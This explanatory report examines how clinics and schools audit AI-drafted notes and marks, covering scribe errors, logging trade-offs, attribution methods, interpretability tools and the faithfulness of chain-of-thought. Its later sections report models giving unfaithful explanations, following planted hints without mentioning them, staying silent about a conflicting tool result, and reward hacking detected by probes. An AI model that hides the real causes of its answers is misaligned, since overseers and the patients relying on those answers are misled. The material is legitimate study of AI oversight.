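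*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 clinicians. It reports that one draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the AI scribe included that discussion in the note. A doctor who was present can recognise such mistakes, but a reviewer reading the note a year later would have no particular reason to doubt the transplant.

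Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded from real visits and others written for the test. The scribes generated 565 notes, and 618 errors remained after two AI models tried to refute every candidate error that seemed important. The proportion of sampled notes with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied, so the audit doesn't give a useful error rate. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, and two of the scribes recorded it as care the patient had received. Such a note is coherent, so a reader would need to know what the clinician said to find the error.

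Without recordings, researchers have to rely on the memory of the people who were there. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors rated AI drafts of notes on their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors found omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts they assessed. One of the few omissions in the most severe category was a CT scan that the clinician had discussed during the visit. Doctors could catch such omissions from memory when the median gap between visit and rating was about four hours, but their memory would be much less reliable after fourteen months.

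In the case of the missing scan, the radiologist's report was in the prompt, so the recording isn't needed to establish that the clinic had it. But the recording could still change how a reviewer judges the omission. The patient might have told the doctor that the chest clinic was already arranging the repeat scan. If the transcript missed that remark, the recording would be the only evidence of it.

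Clinics have no settled rules on how long to keep such recordings, and Guo and colleagues list retention among the open legal questions about AI in clinical care. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) notes that vendors may store or process both the audio and the transcript, so a clinic may not fully control the files. It therefore needs to know the vendor's deletion schedule before a dispute starts. Schools have a smaller version of this problem with handwritten work. If software converts an essay to text for marking and the school keeps only the text, the student can't show that the software misread a sentence.

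### Approval and attention

The clinic approved its assistant on condition that doctors check every draft. The log shows that the doctor signed this draft, but it can't show that the doctor checked it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested how large the gap between signing and checking can be.

They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 messages from fictional patients, with an AI-drafted reply to each. The doctors could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

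- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of a study of 20 doctors, reports that doctors missed two thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Only five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

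The figures on editing matter most for audit logs. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. In the case of the missing scan, the doctor corrected the dose but signed a plan without the scan, which was more important. An edit shows that a person read part of the text, but it is little evidence that they checked the rest.

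The study was small, and every doctor in it worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell from it how many of these mistakes doctors would have made in writing their own replies. The doctors were also doing an exercise in which no real patient could be harmed. Evidence from live use is more reassuring in some ways. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected results from several health systems where clinicians could use a draft or ignore it. They used about 12% of drafts in one pilot and 20% in another. In a third, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing.

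These clinicians clearly didn't approve every draft. But many of the drafts came from GPT-4, which is now old, and clinicians often rejected them for their tone or irrelevance. Better drafts will probably give doctors fewer reasons to intervene. Biro and colleagues suggest that this is part of the danger, because most of the drafts in their test were fine, which may have made the doctors less alert to the four that weren't.

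#### Guessing at attention from edits and time

Hospitals could try to estimate doctors' attention from what a log does record, such as how much of a draft the doctor changed. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that doctors leave untouched or edit heavily, because a shift over time could be an early sign that their vigilance is changing.

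That seems reasonable for a whole department, but it is a poor way to judge a single note. In the same pilot, doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so leaving a note alone was often the right decision. The vendor calculated the figures, and for technical reasons it could supply them for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

Heavy editing isn't a reliable sign of careful checking either, because a doctor could make many changes without comparing the draft with the patient's record. When Guo and colleagues asked their 30 clinicians why they changed drafts, 17 mentioned correcting the record, 26 making notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 billing, legal or evidentiary reasons. One doctor had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, in case the disease turned up later.

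Even edits by doctors who are looking for clinical problems may not improve the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a test in which doctors reviewed notes by human clinicians and by g-AMIE, an experimental diagnostic system. The reviewing doctors thought they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases, but an independent panel that compared edited notes with unedited ones found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. By contrast, the review cited in *For the record* found that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The kind of error may explain the difference, since a garbled drug name is visible on the page and an omitted scan is not. According to the same review, omissions can be especially hard to spot.

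Time is another possible clue. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The 50 seconds in the missing-scan case looks short by comparison, though simple notes take less time than complicated ones. Very short times are the most useful, because nobody can read a long plan in three seconds. Longer times are ambiguous, since the doctor may have stopped to answer the phone. In one of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading messages, while in another, reading time didn't change. The extra time could mean that doctors checked more carefully, or just that there was more text on the screen.

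Some interfaces make the log even less trustworthy by stating that a message has been reviewed before anyone has seen it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft that ends with a software-written line telling the patient that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. If that person had sent the draft unchanged, the log would have contained a statement of a review that never took place.

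A confirmed mark offers less to analyse than a note, because a teacher who agrees with an 11 has nothing to edit. To get better evidence, the software could ask the teacher for a mark before showing its own, so that the log contains two judgements in a known order. A school could also include a few essays with deliberately wrong suggestions and see whether teachers catch the errors, provided it corrects those marks before students receive them. Both methods use some of the time the software was supposed to save. Planting errors in real patients' plans would be much harder to justify, which is why the evidence on doctors comes mainly from simulations.

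### What fuller logging would cost

A hospital could close several of these gaps by storing every recording, saving every draft and tracking how far down the page each doctor scrolled. Each addition would help with some future dispute, but together they would create a large collection of sensitive material about people, most of whom will never be in one.

*Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* notes that recordings of patients can include details about their mental health, family and money, and warns that a voice or background sounds can help to identify someone. Removing the patient's name from the file doesn't prevent this. The recording may also include a partner or child who came along. In schools, a log of prompts could contain a child's account of trouble at home, typed into a tutoring tool. That is presumably one reason why England's Department for Education wants the reports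 teachers receive to leave out the content.

Keeping too much can also create legal risk for hospitals, warns James Flynn in comments summarised by his firm, Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm that advises health systems. For example, a discarded draft with a wrong diagnosis could be used against a doctor who had noticed the mistake and fixed it. The concern is fair, but it comes from a lawyer whose firm represents hospitals. The same draft might be the best evidence available to a patient whose scan was left out.

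Staff and students may also behave differently once they know their activity is logged. If managers treat unedited notes as a sign of carelessness, doctors can change a word in each note before signing, and if managers measure review time instead, doctors can leave the note open while they do something else. Either measure would then become less useful just as the hospital began to rely on it. A student who knows that a teacher can read every prompt may stop asking the basic questions that a tutoring tool is meant to answer. Closer monitoring of the approved tool could also push people towards personal accounts, where there is no log.

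One answer is to keep full detail only for some events, as MedLog allows. A hospital could select by risk and save everything when a model suggests a drug or a diagnosis. But the risk isn't always apparent beforehand. The missing scan came from a routine visit about blood pressure, which a rule based on the visit's topic would probably have skipped. A rule based on the inputs would have done better, for example by saving the full record whenever the prompt contains a radiologist's recommendation. Adding a random sample would help the hospital estimate how often its model omits things, but would probably miss the note a particular patient asks about.

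Another answer is to keep everything for a limited time. This suits the contested mark quite well, because the student appealed within four weeks, and a school can set its deletion date for shortly after the deadline for appeals. Harm in medicine can take longer to appear. A clinic that deleted its detailed logs after ninety days would have lost the prompt for the missing scan three months before the repeat scan was due, and almost a year before the patient complained. The clinic could keep audio, which is the most intrusive material, for a short time, and prompts and drafts for longer. It would also need a way to stop deletion as soon as somebody raises a concern.

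The lawyers themselves propose separating the material. Alaap Shah of Epstein Becker Green would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, handle drafts and advice under a retention policy, and store system logs and confidence scores in technical files. This keeps the patient's record readable and lets the hospital restrict the technical files to a few people. Flynn would include an AI output in the medical record if it materially informed or documented a clinical decision. By that test, there is a strong case for keeping the draft plan that lacked the scan, since the doctor signed almost all of it.

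Storing the files separately only works if they can be linked. The medical record would need to include the event number so that a reviewer who starts from the signed plan can find the prompt and the ranked search results behind it. The patient would also need to know that a second set of files exists. Otherwise, a patient who asks for "my medical record" could receive a tidy note and never learn that the radiologist's report had ranked last of nine documents.

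## Post-hoc explanations and how they mislead

The log for the contested mark doesn't show which parts of the essay led to the 11. To find out, the school could change the essay and see whether the mark changes, ask the model for its reasons, or examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. Each approach can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

### Scoring the parts of an input

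Input attribution scores each part of an input, called a feature, by its contribution to the output. For an AI that marks essays, the features could be words, paragraphs, or measurements such as length. For a scan, they are usually pixels.

The best-known scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way for a group to divide what its members earned together. A method called SHAP has applied them to AI models since 2017.

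Suppose a model marks essays on two features, good evidence and length. These marks are invented:

| Features present | Mark |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Good evidence only | 7 |
| Length only | 6 |
| Both | 10 |

An essay with both features gets 10, which is 6 more than an essay with neither. How much of the 6 is due to evidence? If we add evidence first, it raises the mark from 4 to 7, a gain of 3. If we add it after length, it raises the mark from 6 to 10, a gain of 4. The Shapley value is the average gain over all possible orders:

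- Evidence: (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5
- Length: (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5

For a model with *n* features, the score of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features in total, the fraction is always ½.

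The scores of 3.5 for evidence and 2.5 for length add up to 6, the whole difference between 4 and 10. This property, called completeness, makes it look as if each feature earned its score separately. But evidence alone adds only 3 marks, and length alone adds only 2. The sixth mark comes from having both, and the formula splits it equally between them.

The 4 also depends on a baseline. No essay has zero length, so to make a feature "absent", the software replaces its value with values from the baseline, often a sample of the essays used in training. A different baseline can change every score.

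LIME, a method from 2016, looks only at inputs similar to the original. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the essay.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results, such as mark = *a* + *b* × evidence + *c* × length, and report *b* and *c* as the scores.

Suppose LIME excluded the essay with neither feature because it was too different from the original. The formula that fits the other three marks gives 4 marks for evidence and 3 for length. It would predict a mark of 3 for the excluded essay, which actually gets 4. SHAP therefore attributes 2.5 marks to length and LIME attributes 3, although neither calculation contains an arithmetic error.

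A saliency map colours the pixels or words to which the output is most sensitive. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each input number changes slightly. Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. LIME and the general form of SHAP only require running the model many times, so a school could use them on a model it reaches through an API.

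### From two features to a whole essay

Two features have four combinations, but 20 paragraphs have over a million, and for 1,000 words the number has 302 digits. Software therefore tries only a sample. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested SHAP on tables of data using 500 sampled combinations. For images, they blocked out pixels in groups.

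Explanations that score words by deleting them can mislead because words depend on one another. Deleting "not" can reverse an argument. Deleting every third word produces text unlike what students hand in, so the scores partly measure how the model reacts to nonsense. Removing whole paragraphs keeps the text readable but can't show which sentence in a paragraph mattered.

Even an accurate saliency score shows only which parts of the input the model was sensitive to, not why. If a saliency map highlights "on the other hand" in an essay, the model may give higher marks to essays that weigh both sides, or just to essays that contain the phrase.

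Prose output is also difficult to handle because v(S) has to be a number, which a mark already is. Researchers can use the probability of a particular word or sentence, but the plan that omits the repeat scan has no sentence about it. The clinic would have to define its own measure, such as the share of drafts that include a repeat scan.

The clinic could then treat the nine retrieved documents as nine features. They have 512 combinations, so generating 20 drafts for each would require 10,240 drafts. That may be reasonable after a serious injury, but not for every complaint. The clinic might find, for example, that including a long document about blood pressure made the drafts less likely to mention the scan. Its engineers could use that finding, even though it wouldn't show whether the patient needed the scan.

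### Known failures of attribution

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until the networks could no longer recognise anything. Saliency maps that reflected what the networks had learned should have changed completely. Some did, but those from a method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same, largely because the method was picking out edges in the image. A doctor could see a nodule outlined on such a map even if the nodule had not affected the network's output.

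Simple gradients passed this test, so it discredited only some saliency methods. Passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent what they do. Williamson relays a recommendation that exam boards use saliency methods to check whether a system marks groups of students differently, but warns that these methods can produce misleading explanations.

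Explanation methods can also disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example in which SHAP gave different scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. It wasn't clear which was correct. Agreement would have been only mildly reassuring, because two methods can share a flaw.

#### When a score of zero means nothing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that when features don't interact, each gets the score it would have got on its own.

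If a model marks essays by length alone, completeness requires the score for length to equal the essay's mark minus the average mark in the baseline. When a 900-word essay gets 11 and the average is also 11, length scores 0, even though it is the only thing the model uses and another 100 words might add two marks. The score is a poor guide to what a small change would do because it depends on how the model marks other essays, some of them very different from this one.

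The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide, for example, whether changing a feature would change the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Both are for the worst case among all the models under consideration. The theorem says:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. This matters in medicine, where people have relied on such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the survival result, but a value near zero doesn't show this in general.

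Explanation methods may work better on real models than in the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five containing tables and three containing images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and a related method called SmoothGrad did much better on some of the table datasets, but no method did well on the images.

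The case against using these scores on language models is weaker. None of the experiments used text, and the proof assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be extended to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or deleted has only two. The result is good reason to distrust a SHAP score for an essay until someone has checked it, but it doesn't prove that the score is useless.

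*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features tend to occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking puts every feature in order. For example, longer essays often contain more evidence, so a company could train its marker twice and get two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on length and the other on evidence. Any single ranking would be wrong about one of them. But the student is asking about the version that suggested 11, and the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for that version.

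#### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test it. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, they can calculate how many runs this takes. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting such an effect. Five runs give the same chance for a single feature, according to their formula.

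The student's question is narrow in this way because it concerns a single paragraph. Comparing the marks with and without that paragraph gives a result that is easier to interpret than a coloured map of the essay, though it doesn't explain the whole 11.

### Asking the model why

A teacher can ask the model "Why did you give this essay 11?" and get a fluent explanation within seconds. The model generates it from a new prompt, which contains the essay, the mark scheme, the mark of 11 and the question. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the calculation that produced the mark.

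*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its calculation. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation inside the model. One path estimated that the total was in the nineties. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

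This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition in whatever way produced correct answers. Its reply is a good justification of 95, since anyone can follow the steps and check the total, but it doesn't describe how the model got there. One small sum on an older model can't show how often this happens, only that an explanation can be clear and mathematically correct yet unfaithful.

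Self-explanations are sometimes connected to the earlier calculation. Within a conversation, a model processes new tokens using its internal activity from earlier ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) cites work in which models could sometimes name a concept that a researcher had inserted into that activity. A self-explanation may therefore contain some real information about the cause, but the teacher can't tell which parts are real by reading it.

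They also give two reasons why asking a model a follow-up question is a weak way to find out what was going on inside it earlier. The model can use the whole conversation to work out something it hadn't worked out at the time, and its report may not be honest.

The wording of a question can make a post-hoc explanation more misleading. If the clinic asks "Why did you leave out the repeat scan?", the assistant can infer that there should have been one. It might apologise and say that it concentrated on blood pressure because that was the purpose of the visit. It could give the same answer if it had never received the radiologist's report. The clinic may also be asking a newer version of the assistant, which had no part in the original draft.

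A school can test how much a model's rationale depends on the mark by changing the 11 in the conversation to 14 and asking why the essay got 14. If the model produces an equally confident justification for the 14, its justification for the 11 is poor evidence of how it reached that mark. But Williamson notes that people can't give complete and faithful accounts of their own decisions either.

### Looking inside the model

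As a model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. These record what the model computed at the time, so they are more direct evidence than the explanation it gives afterward, but people can't read them without further tools.

#### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a model's activations. To build one for the clinic, they could collect activations from prompts with and without an outstanding scan recommendation, and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe then detected the recommendation while the assistant was drafting the plan, that would show that the information had reached the part of the model they probed, but not that the assistant had used it.

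Probes work best when people know in advance what they want to ask. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a higher score on a task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests a model's individual neurons as detectors, with no extra training. The neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

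#### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how one step of a calculation led to another. They first train a second network to break the activations down into features people can recognise, such as "ends in 5". They then estimate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph. To check the graph, they can change a feature inside the model and see whether the output changes as expected. Researchers found the two paths in the addition example using this kind of method.

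A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is closer to what can go wrong in a clinic. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced its reply more than the tool's result. Someone reading only the reply would have assumed that the 491 came from the tool.

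#### Turning activations into text

The same paper introduces the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary prose. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first part turns a list of activations, *h*, into a short text. The second part sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list, *ĥ*:

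loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information. In the paper's tests, the rebuilt lists captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

These texts have sometimes led researchers to the real cause of a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

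Researchers also tested whether the text descriptions of a model's activations describe something that affects its output. The model was writing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". They edited the description to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

The texts also contain many false statements. One text named a Korean historical source that wasn't in the passage the model was reading, although the passage was about Korean history. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks only compared statements about the input with the input itself, which a reader can't do for statements about what the model was "thinking".

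Suppose an AI draft left out a scan for a nodule, and the model's post-hoc explanation was that another department was handling the nodule. The clinic shouldn't give that as the reason for the omission in its letter to the patient. It could test the explanation by adding a line to the prompt saying that nobody had arranged a scan and checking whether the new drafts included one.

#### Where these tools stand, and who can use them

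Researchers still cannot fully explain large models, and two leading teams have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

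Cammarata is less cautious about the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons in even the largest models are understandable, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing why all of them together produced an 11.

All these methods need the model's activations, and a clinic or school that uses a hosted Claude, GPT or Gemini model can't get them. The provider could investigate for its customer. Lindsey describes a growing need for such investigations, but the examples are serious incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems. A provider is unlikely to give a disputed essay mark the same attention.

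Organisations that run open-weight models have more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained translators for several popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts active in a model's middle layers. They provide a public demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

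With an open-weight model, the clinic could also investigate an old case. If it had kept the exact model files, its engineers could feed the logged prompt and draft back through the model and recalculate the activations. They wouldn't need to sample a new draft, so the result should match the original apart from small rounding differences. But the clinic would still need someone who could interpret the activations, and few clinics employ such a person.

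### Marking systems that experts can read

How much of this work a school needs depends on the kind of marking system it uses. Williamson compares four kinds. A feature-based engine combines measurements that its designers chose, such as the range of vocabulary. A deep neural network finds its own patterns in essays that people have marked. The third kind is an existing language model trained further on marked essays. The fourth is a general-purpose language model given the mark scheme in a prompt, as in the contested case.

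| Property | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked essays | Language model trained further on marked essays | Language model given a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how it produces a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marks depend on features relevant to the exam | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
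| Same essay always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Training data can be fully specified | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| May learn bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| May learn bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An expert can read the effect of length directly from the formula of a simple feature-based engine. Attribution methods also work well here. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.

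Readable systems can still mark badly. Williamson explains that designers may include a feature such as length because it brings the marks closer to those of human examiners, even if the exam isn't meant to test length. A student might then get a faithful explanation, that the essay lost two marks for being short, and have good reason to object. Explanations can also be hard to follow when an engine uses many features (Williamson's example is 1,500), and companies may refuse to disclose the details of their formulas.

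Some systems combine the two approaches. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first judges concepts that people understand, and a simpler model turns those judgements into a mark. For the history essay, one concept might be whether the writer weighs an opposing view. If the system had recorded "no", the student could point to the third page and dispute that one judgement, although nobody could easily explain how the neural network had made it.

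## Reasoning traces and whether the written steps drove the answer

When the school asks a model why it gave an essay a mark of 11, the model's reply comes too late to have affected the mark. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and feeds into it, so the written steps could have affected the result.

For a prompt *x*, a trace *r*, an answer *a* and a later explanation *e*, the two orders are:

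Trace, then answer: P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Answer, then explanation: P(a, e | x) = P(a | x) × P(e | x, a)

The probability of the answer can depend on the trace *r* but not on *e*, so the trace can be part of the computation, but it need not be. If the model would give the same answer whatever steps it had written, P(a | x, r) is the same for every *r*.

A single trace can contain both steps that affected the answer and steps that didn't. Suppose the essay marker writes "knowledge 4, argument 4, evidence 3" in its trace, adds these up and suggests 11. If an engineer changed the argument mark in the trace to 6 and let the model continue, it would probably suggest 13, so the total does depend on the written numbers. But the model may have settled on the 4 for argument because the essay was short, before it wrote that the essay lacked an opposing view. That criticism would then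 have had no effect on the mark.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can fail to reflect the real calculation:

- The model has already settled on an answer after reading the prompt, and the steps only justify it.
- The model needs the extra tokens to work out the answer, but the words in them don't describe that work.
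- The exact choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites some evidence that models settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. One study used probes on models' activations and found that the models often committed to an answer early in the trace and then kept reasoning. Another found that steps had less and less influence on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of the trace.

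### Faithful, plausible and monitorable

A trace is monitorable for a property if a reader can use it to detect that property more accurately than by guessing. The reader may be a person or another AI model, which researchers call a monitor. A monitorable trace need not be faithful or plausible.

Suppose the clinic had run an open-weight model and saved its trace, which included the line "radiology will arrange the nodule follow-up". The line is plausible, but it is faithful only if that assumption helped cause the omission. Even if it didn't, a doctor who read the line before signing could have noticed that the plan lacked a scan and added one. A monitorable trace could therefore be enough to prevent the error, but the clinic would need a faithful one to tell the patient why the error happened.

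Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They support this with two case studies of open-weight models.

In one study, the models looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in one model's activations that was associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is modest evidence that the written step influenced the verdict. But a jury of three AI models was poor at judging the analyses, even though it saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. It gave the right label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) to 42% of that model's analyses, while labelling every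 one "correct" would have scored 53%.

In the other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so nobody could confirm that the traces were faithful. The monitor may not have needed the traces, because a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well.

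Customers of hosted models receive, at best, a summary of the trace. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out hesitation and changes of direction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Testing the summary is therefore a poor substitute for testing the trace.

### How researchers test the written steps

The commonest test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
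2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a professor believes the answer is B".
3. Pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace or the visible reply mentions the hint.

If the hint changed the answer, an account that leaves it out is missing a real cause. But an account can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

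A different test intervenes on the steps:

1. Let the model write a trace and an answer.
2. Delete a step, cut the trace short, or insert a mistake.
3. Have the model continue from the altered trace to a new answer.
4. Compare the two answers.

One way to test whether a model relied on its written steps is to remove some of them or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it never does, the model probably didn't need those steps, though the remaining steps may be enough to reach the same answer, or the model may correct the mistake. Another version of the test rewords the trace while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording contained information that a reader couldn't see. Davies and Bearman note that no single test detects all three of the failures they describe.

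Young summarises the studies that established these methods. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased traces, and found that models could still answer correctly when their stated reasoning was disrupted. Researchers at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models in 2025. For some types of hint, the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint's influence only 25% of the time.

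In the summer of 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a paper on catching misbehaviour by reading reasoning traces. They called this "a new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It examined short rationales that the models were asked to include in their replies, not the hidden reasoning traces.

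For the hint test, the researchers added one line to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." In one condition the hint was always wrong.

| Result on 100 questions | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint in the rationale | 0% | 51% | 0% |

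A doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's rationales would have seen no sign that one added line, a wrong hint, had reversed most of the correct answers. Claude mentioned the wrong hint more often, but followed it 80% of the time whether or not the rationale mentioned it. None of the models mentioned the hint when it was correct.

The test is artificial in one respect, because a line that states the correct answer is close to an instruction, which these models are trained to follow. Software also identified mentions of the hint by searching for phrases such as "according to the hint", so it could have missed subtler ones. Still, clinical prompts do contain suggestions. A referral letter may name the diagnosis that another doctor expects, and if a model adopts it without mentioning the letter, its answer can look like an independent second opinion.

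The researchers also tested a subtler influence by giving each model three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Earlier studies found larger effects from the position of the answer, so a result from one kind of cue, or one generation of models, may not hold for another.

#### What the deletion test did and didn't show

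For the deletion test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked it again. Only 10% to 12% of these deletions changed the answer. They conclude that many of the stated steps probably didn't drive the answers.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the hints. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the paper's example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and an unusual blood smear, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. Blanking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the other two clues, and the question's next sentence still mentions "multiple bacterial infections" that put the baby in hospital. A model could use all three clues, report them faithfully, and still give the same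 answer when any one is missing.

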